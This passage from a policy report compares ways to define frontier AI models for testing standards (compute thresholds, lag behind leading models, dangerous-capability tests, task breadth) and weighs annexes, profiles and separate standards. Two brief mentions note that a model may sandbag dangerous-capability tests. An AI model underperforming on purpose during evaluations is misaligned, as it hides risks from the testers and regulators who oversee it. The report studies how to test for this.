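This is just over the European threshold and about an eighth of the Californian one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow an error of 30%, so the true figure could be as low as 0.84 × 10²⁵, which is below the European threshold, or as high as 1.56 × 10²⁵.

A major advantage of compute is that the developer can estimate it before training starts. The Commission expects developers to do so, and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to pass the threshold. Compute is harder for outsiders to estimate. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI may infer the compute from benchmark scores. For models whose compute was known, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

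The figure also depends on what the developer has to count. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. The Commission counts the computing used to generate private training data, even data the developer throws away, but not the computing used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore have much of the larger model's ability but a low official total.

Other gains in ability barely affect total training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A model may also do better with more computing time per answer, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found no compute-threshold rules that impose a duty based on this. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and the compute used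 to run the model. This measure would probably track ability better, but users can often choose how long a model works on an answer, so the developer would have no single figure to report before release.

Ranking models by training compute can even put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and gives it 126 points on its index of general capability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 148. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart. Only GPT-4, the much weaker model, is over the European threshold. The Commission can correct such errors by designating a model below the threshold or by accepting a developer's argument that a model above it isn't among the most advanced, but both require someone to examine what the model can do.

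### Distance from the leading models

Brundage and colleagues would use a broad set of benchmarks to measure the one-year limit in their auditing proposal, so the limit depends directly on capability. They quote a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, which defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

Anyone with access to a model and suitable benchmarks can apply this rule, but only after the model has been trained. The developer can't be sure in advance whether the standard will cover its model, because that depends partly on what competitors release.

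Which models the rule would cover also depends on the benchmark. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. All these gaps are under a year, so the rule would cover the best open-weight models whichever test it used. But a model somewhat behind them could be within the limit on public tests and outside it on private ones.

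Brundage and colleagues also point out that the number of models covered depends on the pace of progress. Few models will beat the previous year's best if scores hardly rise, but dozens may if scores rise quickly.

### Measured dangerous capability

A standard could instead cover any model that exceeds a set level of skill at something dangerous. The US government does this for hacking, using the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. This criterion is the most directly related to the harm people want to prevent, and it can apply to models of any size or type.

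Applying a capability threshold requires a trained model and people who know how to test for dangerous capabilities. The threshold is also circular, because a developer would have to run the test to find out whether the standard required it. Running cheap tests before expensive ones, as the Forum suggests for risk assessments, could solve this if the cheap tests covered all but the smallest models.

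The criterion also has the weaknesses of such tests. The standard can miss a dangerous model if testers elicit its capabilities poorly or the model sandbags, and it can cover a harmless one if the test is only a quiz on textbook knowledge. Tests also can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

### Breadth of tasks

EU law defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. The European Commission decided it could not list those tasks, so its rough indicator is more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it.

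Suppose a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model to read chest X-rays and restricts its output to the classifier's three labels. Wang and colleagues, who classify models by how developers built them, would still call it general-purpose, but the company could write a specification for the product almost as easily as for the original classifier. A testing standard would do better to classify models by what the finished product can do.

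A developer can usually tell early on, without special equipment, whether it is building a broad model. It is harder to decide how many tasks a model must handle to count as broad. Sun and colleagues describe a framework by Burden and others that examines four groups of abilities, including quantitative reasoning and the learning of new concepts. Testers can measure these abilities, but someone still has to choose the cut-off.

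Of the 17 jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample that define general-purpose AI or a similar class, 15 rely on a written description, the type of content produced, or both. The other two, the EU and South Korea, add a numerical threshold and a power to designate models.

### Four models compared

Applying all the criteria to the same four models shows how much they differ. The models are invented, with these assumptions:

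- **New flagship.** It has a trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens, so it took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It leads the general benchmarks and exceeds a fixed limit on hacking skill.
- **Small distilled model.** It has 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The flagship wrote a trillion of those tokens, adding about 2 × 10²⁴. The model is eight months behind the leaders and exceeds the hacking limit only if testers allow many attempts.
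- **Biological design model.** It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, taking about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It exceeds a fixed limit on skill at designing viruses but can't answer ordinary questions.
- **Year-old frontier model.** It took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is now 13 months behind the leaders. Open-weight models match it, and it is below the hacking limit.

Gaps like these exist between real models. On Epoch AI's scores, GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, is at about the level the best models had reached seven months earlier. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher in April than GPT-5.1, a leading model from the previous November, though the margins of error overlap.

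| Model | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP (California) | Within a year of the leaders | Over a danger limit | Wide range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New flagship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, hacking | Yes |
| Small distilled model | No | No | Yes | Depends on elicitation | Yes |
| Biological design model | No | No | No | Yes, biology | No |
| Year-old frontier model | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

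Every criterion covers the flagship, but no two columns are the same. The European entries reflect only the compute threshold, not any later designation or successful appeal. The distilled model's entry also assumes that regulators treat it as a separate model. The Commission counts a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so some of the duties that apply to the flagship might extend to a small version from the same company.

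### Dangerous narrow models

The biological model supports a serious objection to separate guidance for general-purpose AI. If the aim is to prevent severe harm, generality looks like the wrong criterion, because some narrow models may be dangerous and many general-purpose ones are not. For example, one of the European Commission's examples of a language model over the 10²³ threshold has only 1.5 billion parameters, and few people would expect such a model to help much with a weapon.

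The biological model is assumed to be the same size as Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released with its partners in 2025. Evo 2 was trained on DNA sequences, and its training compute was less than a quarter of the European threshold. Epoch AI searched for biology models above that threshold and found none that had been publicly disclosed. Also in 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

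Those viruses don't infect people, and Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. The researchers were also experts with a laboratory, so the experiment doesn't show what a novice could do. It is still evidence that a model can help design a virus without being able to hold a conversation. Schwab and colleagues treat help with biological weapons as a risk that narrow AI doesn't pose, which now looks too simple. Brundage and colleagues accept that narrow systems outside their definition may be dangerous and suggest extra thresholds for particular kinds of risk.

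The objection is right about severe risk, but the specification problem does come from generality. The developer of a biological model knows that its inputs and outputs are DNA sequences, and can name the most worrying results in advance, such as a working virus that infects people, though testing for them may be difficult and unsafe. The developer of a small chatbot can't list everything the chatbot may do, though most of the surprises will probably be harmless.

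The two grounds for separate guidance therefore apply to different sets of models. Severe risk applies to the flagship, the biological model and perhaps the distilled model. The specification problem applies to the flagship, the distilled model and the year-old model. The Forum's letter uses both grounds to argue for one appendix, but only the flagship clearly falls under both.

The division between specialized and general-purpose models isn't always clear. Evo 2 learned by predicting the next letter of DNA, but it can also estimate whether a mutation is harmful, which nobody specifically trained it to do. Its developers therefore had to discover some of its abilities after training, though all of these were within biology. A frontier model with tools might also operate a biological model for someone who couldn't do so alone, and testing either model separately would miss that.

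### When the frontier moves

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP by about mid-2025, and GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be over 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

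Developers also learn to get the same performance from less computing. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, well below the European threshold. Over time, a fixed rule therefore covers more models that are no longer exceptional and misses increasingly capable ones.

The Commission can change the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Raising the threshold would remove older and weaker models from the list, but it would not add Kimi K2.5.

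A relative rule keeps up with progress, but it stops covering older models. When Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, above the 147.3 of o3, a leading model from a year earlier, so the Forum's definition would have covered it. By late November, seven months later, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, had been available for a year. Kimi K2.6 would then no longer have qualified, though its abilities were the same and nobody could recall its weights.

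That may be acceptable for an expensive search for new abilities, which is less useful once testers have examined several stronger models. It makes less sense for a duty to report incidents, since people can still cause harm with an older model.

### A trigger for each duty

A standard doesn't have to put every model inside or outside a single category. It could attach a trigger to each duty, based on the problem that the duty addresses:

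| Duty | Possible trigger | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Report the prompts, attempts and computing time used in tests | Results depend on how the tester prompts the model | All four; users prompt the biological model with DNA |
| Search for abilities that aren't on the list | The model is broad, and either scores above every model already searched or accepts a new type of input | Flagship |
| Contain tests and notify outsiders | The model can act on outside systems during a test | Any of the four, if it has the tools |
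| Have specialists assess biological risks | The developer trained it mainly on biological sequences with more than a set amount of compute, or it scores highly on a biology screen | Biological model, and any other that scores highly on the screen |
| Give customers notice of changes | Other firms build products on the model | Any of the four |
| Open the company to a deep outside audit | The company has a model within a year of the leaders | The companies behind the flagship and the distilled model |

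The X-ray classifier would trigger none of these duties, unless other firms built products on it.

This approach has precedents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. EU law already has separate levels for general-purpose models and for those with systemic risk. Under a European Commission rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then it generally has to document only what it changed.

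A single category would either impose biological assessments on developers of harmless chatbots or exempt the developer of a model that designs viruses. Separate triggers would avoid this problem, although they would be harder to administer. A small company would have to check six conditions instead of one, and could dispute each of them with an assessor. Lawmakers may also prefer a single number that is easy to remember.

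Each duty would also need a trigger that can be measured by the time the duty applies. Before training, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, what data it will train on and how broad the model is meant to be. That is enough to decide whether to reserve computers, book specialists and set aside money for tests. The developer can measure benchmark scores and dangerous skills only later, when it has to choose safeguards and decide whether to release the model. Compute is therefore a reasonable trigger for preparing to test a model, even though it is a poor measure of how dangerous the model turns out to be.

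## One standard, an annex, a profile or a separate standard

The trigger attached to each duty determines which models the duty covers. The duty also has to be written into a document, and the form of that document affects how detailed the duty can be, who can change it, and which text a developer should follow when two conflict.

A single duty is enough to compare the options: documenting elicitation effort, without which a failed test for a dangerous ability means little.

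### The same duty in four documents

| Form | How the duty might read | Who revises it | If two texts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high-level standard | "Record the set-up of each test in enough detail for its purpose" | The standard's committee | There is only one text |
| Common standard with an annex | The same sentence, plus a list for models that respond to prompts: prompts tried, tools, attempts, computing budget, further training | The same committee, usually on the same schedule | The committee can say in the text which part prevails |
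| Common framework with a profile | The framework's general sentence, with the list under the same number in the profile | The profile's publisher, at any time | Users choose, unless a customer or a law names one profile |
| Free-standing standard | The list, a minimum effort for each kind of test, and its own definitions | Its own committee | A law, a contract or an assessor has to decide |

Under the high-level standard, the developer of the X-ray classifier could write that it used images in the same format as the hospital's, and the frontier developer could write that it used its usual prompts. An assessor would find it hard to fault either statement, although readers would learn almost nothing from the second.

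With an annex, a developer reads the common text, checks whether the annex applies, and fills in the list if it does. The X-ray developer can stop once it sees that the annex doesn't apply. An annex can be normative, which means that it binds anyone who claims to follow the standard, or informative, which means that it only gives advice. The Frontier Model Forum asked for "separate detailed guidance", which sounds more like the informative kind. NIST faced the same choice in its other zero draft, on documentation for datasets and models. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) asked reviewers which parts of the templates to require, recommend or offer as suggestions. For elicitation, the list could be binding, since any developer can report how many attempts it allowed, while advice on how many to allow could stay informative.

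Anyone using a profile has to read it together with the general standard. A separate standard may be enough on its own to test the model, but its users will also need the general standard if the model goes into an ordinary product.

The documents are quite likely to conflict. A general standard might sensibly tell evaluators to test a system as its users will run it, but testers looking for a dangerous ability often have to remove the model's refusals. A committee that writes both rules can specify when each applies. If two committees write them separately, a developer may fail one assessment for doing what the other requires.

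### General and detailed wording

The general sentence in the table fits every system because it leaves out the details that differ between them. If the committee adds "list every prompt tried", the X-ray developer has nothing to list. If it adds "allow at least ten attempts at each task", the rule may suit a hacking test but not a test of filling in hospital forms, where only the first attempt counts. Ten may also soon be too few if attempts become cheap enough for an attacker to make a thousand. Each added detail narrows the range of systems the rule fits and usually means it will need revising sooner.

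European officials ran into this problem in February 2025, when they reviewed all the draft standards for the EU's AI Act. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that one of the main problems was the "level of granularity" of the technical requirements. The high-level sentence on elicitation would fail the checklist its reviewers used, which said that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible.

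The detailed version might not pass either, because under another item on the checklist, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A record of elicitation effort is mostly evidence of how well the testers worked. European standards can cover a company's conduct, as the quality management standard does, but a committee would have to decide carefully where such a rule belongs.

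Drafters can reduce the trade-off by making a requirement conditional. "If the result depends on how the tester prompts the system, list the prompts tried" fits both a classifier and a frontier model without mentioning frontier AI. This works well for reporting but less well for instructions on how to run a test, because a standard with conditions for every type of AI would soon be too long for most users.

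### What other commenters asked for

Some other comments on NIST's outline contain the same tension between general and detailed wording. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, praised NIST for not prescribing methods, but also asked for a library of recommended metrics, each with a mathematical definition, so that organisations could choose those that fit their situation and legal duties. A library would make results easier to compare, but unless a developer had to choose its metric before testing, it could still choose the one on which its model does best.

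TechNet also wanted a section on AI agents, covering long-term planning, unintended consequences, and safe interaction with databases, outside systems and other agents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business federation, wrote that agents "may merit dedicated guidance within the framework". Both asked NIST to move adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, from the appendix to the main text. The two letters share a date and many requests, so they probably count for less than two independent opinions.

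Hugging Face (2025) praised the general framework but wanted it to include accepted thresholds for validity and reliability, checks for leaked test questions, and criteria for retiring benchmarks that have become too easy. It also suggested adding appendices with case studies and step-by-step methods, and helping organisations that can't afford much testing.

Of these commenters, only the Frontier Model Forum asked for separate guidance on frontier models. TechNet, the Chamber and Hugging Face didn't address the question. Their letters are better evidence that users want detailed guidance than that they want it in a separate frontier document. The two requests about agents suggest a different division, because an agent section would cover a simple booking agent but might not cover a frontier model without tools.

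NIST moved specific methods to an appendix because they are diverse and in some cases immature, but in its note to reviewers it invited suggestions for other ways of dealing with them.

### NIST's framework and its profiles

NIST has already combined a general framework with profiles. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with numbered subcategories. A profile follows the same numbering and adds guidance for one class of systems or uses. NIST released a profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, in July 2024. Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley published a profile for general-purpose AI in 2023 and revised it in January 2025.

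Under Measure 1.1 of the framework, organisations choose ways to measure their most significant risks and document the risks they can't or won't measure. The X-ray developer can do that without more help. Under the same number, the Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues adds guidance on red teams and benchmark tests of dangerous abilities, and a list of elicitation details would fit there too. A developer can compare the two texts line by line. The profile also marks nine steps as the minimum for its users, so they can't pick only the easy parts.

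A profile can be updated without changing the framework. The 2025 revision added material on sandbagging and on models that recognise their situation, and NIST did not have to revise its own document. Barrett and colleagues left further work on AI agents for a later version.

But anyone can write a profile, and the two in this example overlap, since a frontier language model falls under both. The biological design model from the previous section is generative but not general-purpose, so it falls under NIST's profile and outside Berkeley's main subject. Barrett and colleagues dealt with part of the overlap by adding actions from NIST's profile to their own. They also published a separate mapping of their guidance to other standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act, and someone has to update it whenever one of those changes.

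A profile is also easy to ignore. A developer can follow NIST's framework without opening either profile and still truthfully tell a customer that it uses the framework, so the customer has to know enough to ask for the profile by name.

### Europe's standards and its separate code

The EU has gone further in separating the two kinds of AI. Its AI Act regulates AI systems by the risk of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities, and developers use different documents for each.

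For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the European Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards. If a company follows one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the product doesn't comply. For general-purpose models, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

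According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and was pointing their developers to the Code, which doesn't bring the presumption of conformity. The Act would allow harmonised standards for these models too, so the difference in treatment comes from the Commission's requests rather than the law.

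The Code is specialised, but much of it is still general. It consists of commitments, each divided into measures. Under Commitment 8, a developer of a model with systemic risk has to:

- assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks;
- give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power;
- promote a healthy risk culture.

In October 2026, more than a year after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how to interpret this one commitment. It draws on the commitment's wording, the surrounding law, and practice in other safety-critical industries, and adds a detailed checklist for the first measure. A separate document for frontier AI may therefore still lack detail and need further guidance.

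The Code's rule on elicitation is similar. Developers have to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match what realistic misusers could achieve. This wording should stay valid for years, but an assessor has to find out what the state of the art is, often from the developer being assessed.

Products built on general-purpose models fall under both sets of rules. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects, the model and the system, and that different companies are often responsible for them. Suppose a vendor uses a frontier model to screen job applicants and connects it to email and a calendar. The developer tested the model without those tools, and the vendor tested how accurately it ranks candidates, but perhaps neither has tested what the model can do with the email account.

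The general standards don't clearly fill this gap. Nannini and colleagues found that, by early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents. Security researchers had by then classified many of the ways to attack agents, but their work came after the main drafting of the EU's AI cybersecurity standard. The drafts do account for autonomy, and Nannini and colleagues expect them to cover some of the risks from agents.

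Barrett and colleagues propose a rule in the Berkeley profile that could help here. Each organisation would take on the risk tasks for which it has much better access or information than others in the supply chain. The vendor would therefore test the email connection, and the developer would give the vendor its elicitation record to show which tools were missing.

### Test standards and the machinery precedent

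International committees already write separate test standards, but they mostly divide them by task. ISO/IEC 4213 covers ways to measure how well a system classifies things, and its second edition also covers predicting numbers, grouping data and making recommendations. Nannini and colleagues list another draft on evaluating systems that process language and a European draft on computer vision. The X-ray developer could use ISO/IEC 4213 and the computer vision draft to calculate and report sensitivity and specificity. A frontier developer could use parts of all three for tasks it can name, but someone looking for an ability that nobody has listed wouldn't know which task's standard to use.

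SC 42, the international subcommittee for AI, is also developing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. One part gives an overview for AI systems in general, and SC 42 plans separate parts on red teaming and on assessing systems that generate text from prompts. SC 42, which would receive NIST's draft, therefore already accepts common guidance with specialised parts. A new frontier annex could duplicate some of that work, which is presumably why NIST asked reviewers how its outline would fit with existing ISO/IEC guidance.

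Machinery safety is a much older example of the same idea. ISO 12100, a type-A standard, gives all machine makers a general method for finding hazards and reducing risk. A type-B standard deals with one hazard or safeguard on many kinds of machine, as ISO 13850 does for emergency stops. A type-C standard covers one class of machine, as ISO 10218 does for industrial robots. If a type-C standard differs from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C provisions explicitly take precedence for machines built to it.

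The Forum's proposal resembles a type-C standard, with frontier models as the class of machine. But the duties to document elicitation and to contain tests look more like type B, because they also apply to many systems that aren't frontier models, just as an emergency stop is useful on both a robot and a conveyor belt. Following this pattern, a committee would write one short module on elicitation and another on containment, and keep a frontier document for the remaining requirements, such as searching for unlisted abilities.

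The comparison with industrial robots has limits. Robot makers have decades of accident records and know what a robot arm can do, and a robot still counts as industrial when a better one comes out. ISO published an edition of ISO 10218 in 2011 and didn't replace it until 2025. A class defined by how close models are to the best ones would lose most of its members several times in such a period. This is another reason to organise modules by duty, which can stay the same when the models change.

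### What separate documents cost

The most obvious cost is repeated work. A company whose frontier model also runs a high-risk product might have to record the same test in two formats for two assessors. The documents also have to agree with one another. With *n* independent documents, editors have to check

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

pairs for contradictions, which is 15 pairs for six documents. If one of the six is a common framework and the other five use its terms and numbering, editors can do most of the checking by comparing each of the five with the framework. This favours annexes and profiles over free-standing standards.

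Differing definitions of a term such as "risk" can contribute to the need for a separate standard. The Commission ruled that companies could not use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because the two texts define risk differently. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while in the Act it combines the probability and severity of harm. A developer could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well and still neglect the risk of harm. CEN and CENELEC had to write a new standard, and a company that sells both in Europe and elsewhere may now want to follow both standards.

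Separate documents also give more influence to the few companies that know the subject. A general testing committee includes hospitals, makers of medical devices and software firms that can challenge a frontier developer's proposal. A committee on frontier models would have fewer such members, and many of its experts would work for the companies the standard covers or depend on them for access. They might propose a minimum for elicitation so weak that every member already meets it, or one so expensive that only the largest firms could afford it, which could keep competitors out of the market.

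The dispute about Europe's AI committee suggests that industry influence can be a problem in a general forum too. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that big technology companies dominate the committee. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission replied that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that, according to a committee questionnaire, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission had no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. A head count also can't show who writes most of the text.

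The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more open. A frontier committee would need openness rules even more, including public disclosure of affiliations and a record of who proposed each requirement. It would also need funding for outside participants. The EU pays the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, but such groups still find the length and cost of the process a serious obstacle.

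### How long standards take

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the quality management standard took effect on 14 October 2026, 41 months after the request. The delays were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

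Other drafts are later still. CEN and CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, was due to go out for comment in August 2025 but went out in May 2026, and its listing gives a forecast publication date of January 2027. Their draft on keeping logs, *prEN 18229-1*, was due for comment in February 2025 but went out 15 months late, and its listing gives a forecast of May 2027.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that some drafts could skip the formal vote if national members approved them at the comment stage. Committees would then address the comments in the next version. The two bodies call this exceptional and temporary. It would be tolerable for a list of things to report, because a missing item can be added in the next edition, but riskier for a pass mark, which companies might rely on for years before committees addressed the objections.

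The Code of Practice took much less time. Hugging Face commented on the first draft in November 2024, and the final version came out eight months later. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Code's drafters didn't need the agreement of national standards bodies and the Code has less legal effect. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides on NIST's project, Dunietz leaves open whether zero drafts will speed up the formal process.

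These dates are a strong argument against putting detailed test methods in the common standard, which is slow to revise. A committee could put the duty to report elicitation there, where it would stay useful for years, and leave advice on prompts, tools and attempts to a profile updated every year. Whoever maintains the profile would need staff, money and some independence from developers. NIST is an obvious candidate, but it doesn't plan to maintain the TEVV document after handing it over, so a profile would need a separate commitment.

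### Measuring whether a standard works

Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, found very little research on whether standards achieve their goals, and even less for emerging technologies such as AI. People often count a standard as a success once a committee publishes it. Lane proposes using the methods economists developed for evaluating public programmes. The evaluator first sets out how the standard is supposed to produce its result, then estimates what would have happened without the standard.

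Suppose a new annex requires frontier developers to report how many attempts they allowed, and the share of their test reports that include this figure rises from 30% to 75% in a year. Some of the rise might have happened anyway. If the share also rose from 20% to 40% among developers of smaller models, whom the annex didn't cover, a better estimate of its effect is

(75 − 30) − (40 − 20) = 25 percentage points

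This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the annex. Lane warns that firms that join voluntary standards may differ from those that don't. There are also few frontier developers. With only six, one company's change of policy would move the share of companies by 17 percentage points, so chance or one manager's decision could easily look like an effect of the standard.

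Better reporting is also only a step towards the real aim of missing fewer dangerous abilities. An evaluator could measure this by counting how often outsiders find, within six months of a release, an ability that the developer had reported as absent. The count would need careful interpretation, because clearer reports may help outsiders find more of what the developer missed.

Lane notes that a standard can be compared with a different kind of standard as well as with no standard. Comparing two kinds of standard is more useful for the dispute between NIST and the Forum, and NIST could do it before publishing anything. It could give 20 testing teams the same model, with an ability that appears only when the right tools are used. Ten teams, chosen at random, would get the general text, and the other ten would get the text with an annex. NIST would then count how many teams in each group found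 the ability, and how many of the rest reported enough for a reader to see what they hadn't tried. With so few teams, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance, but a small difference would hardly justify the extra document. Hugging Face has already asked NIST to try out parts of the framework on existing evaluation platforms before finalising it.
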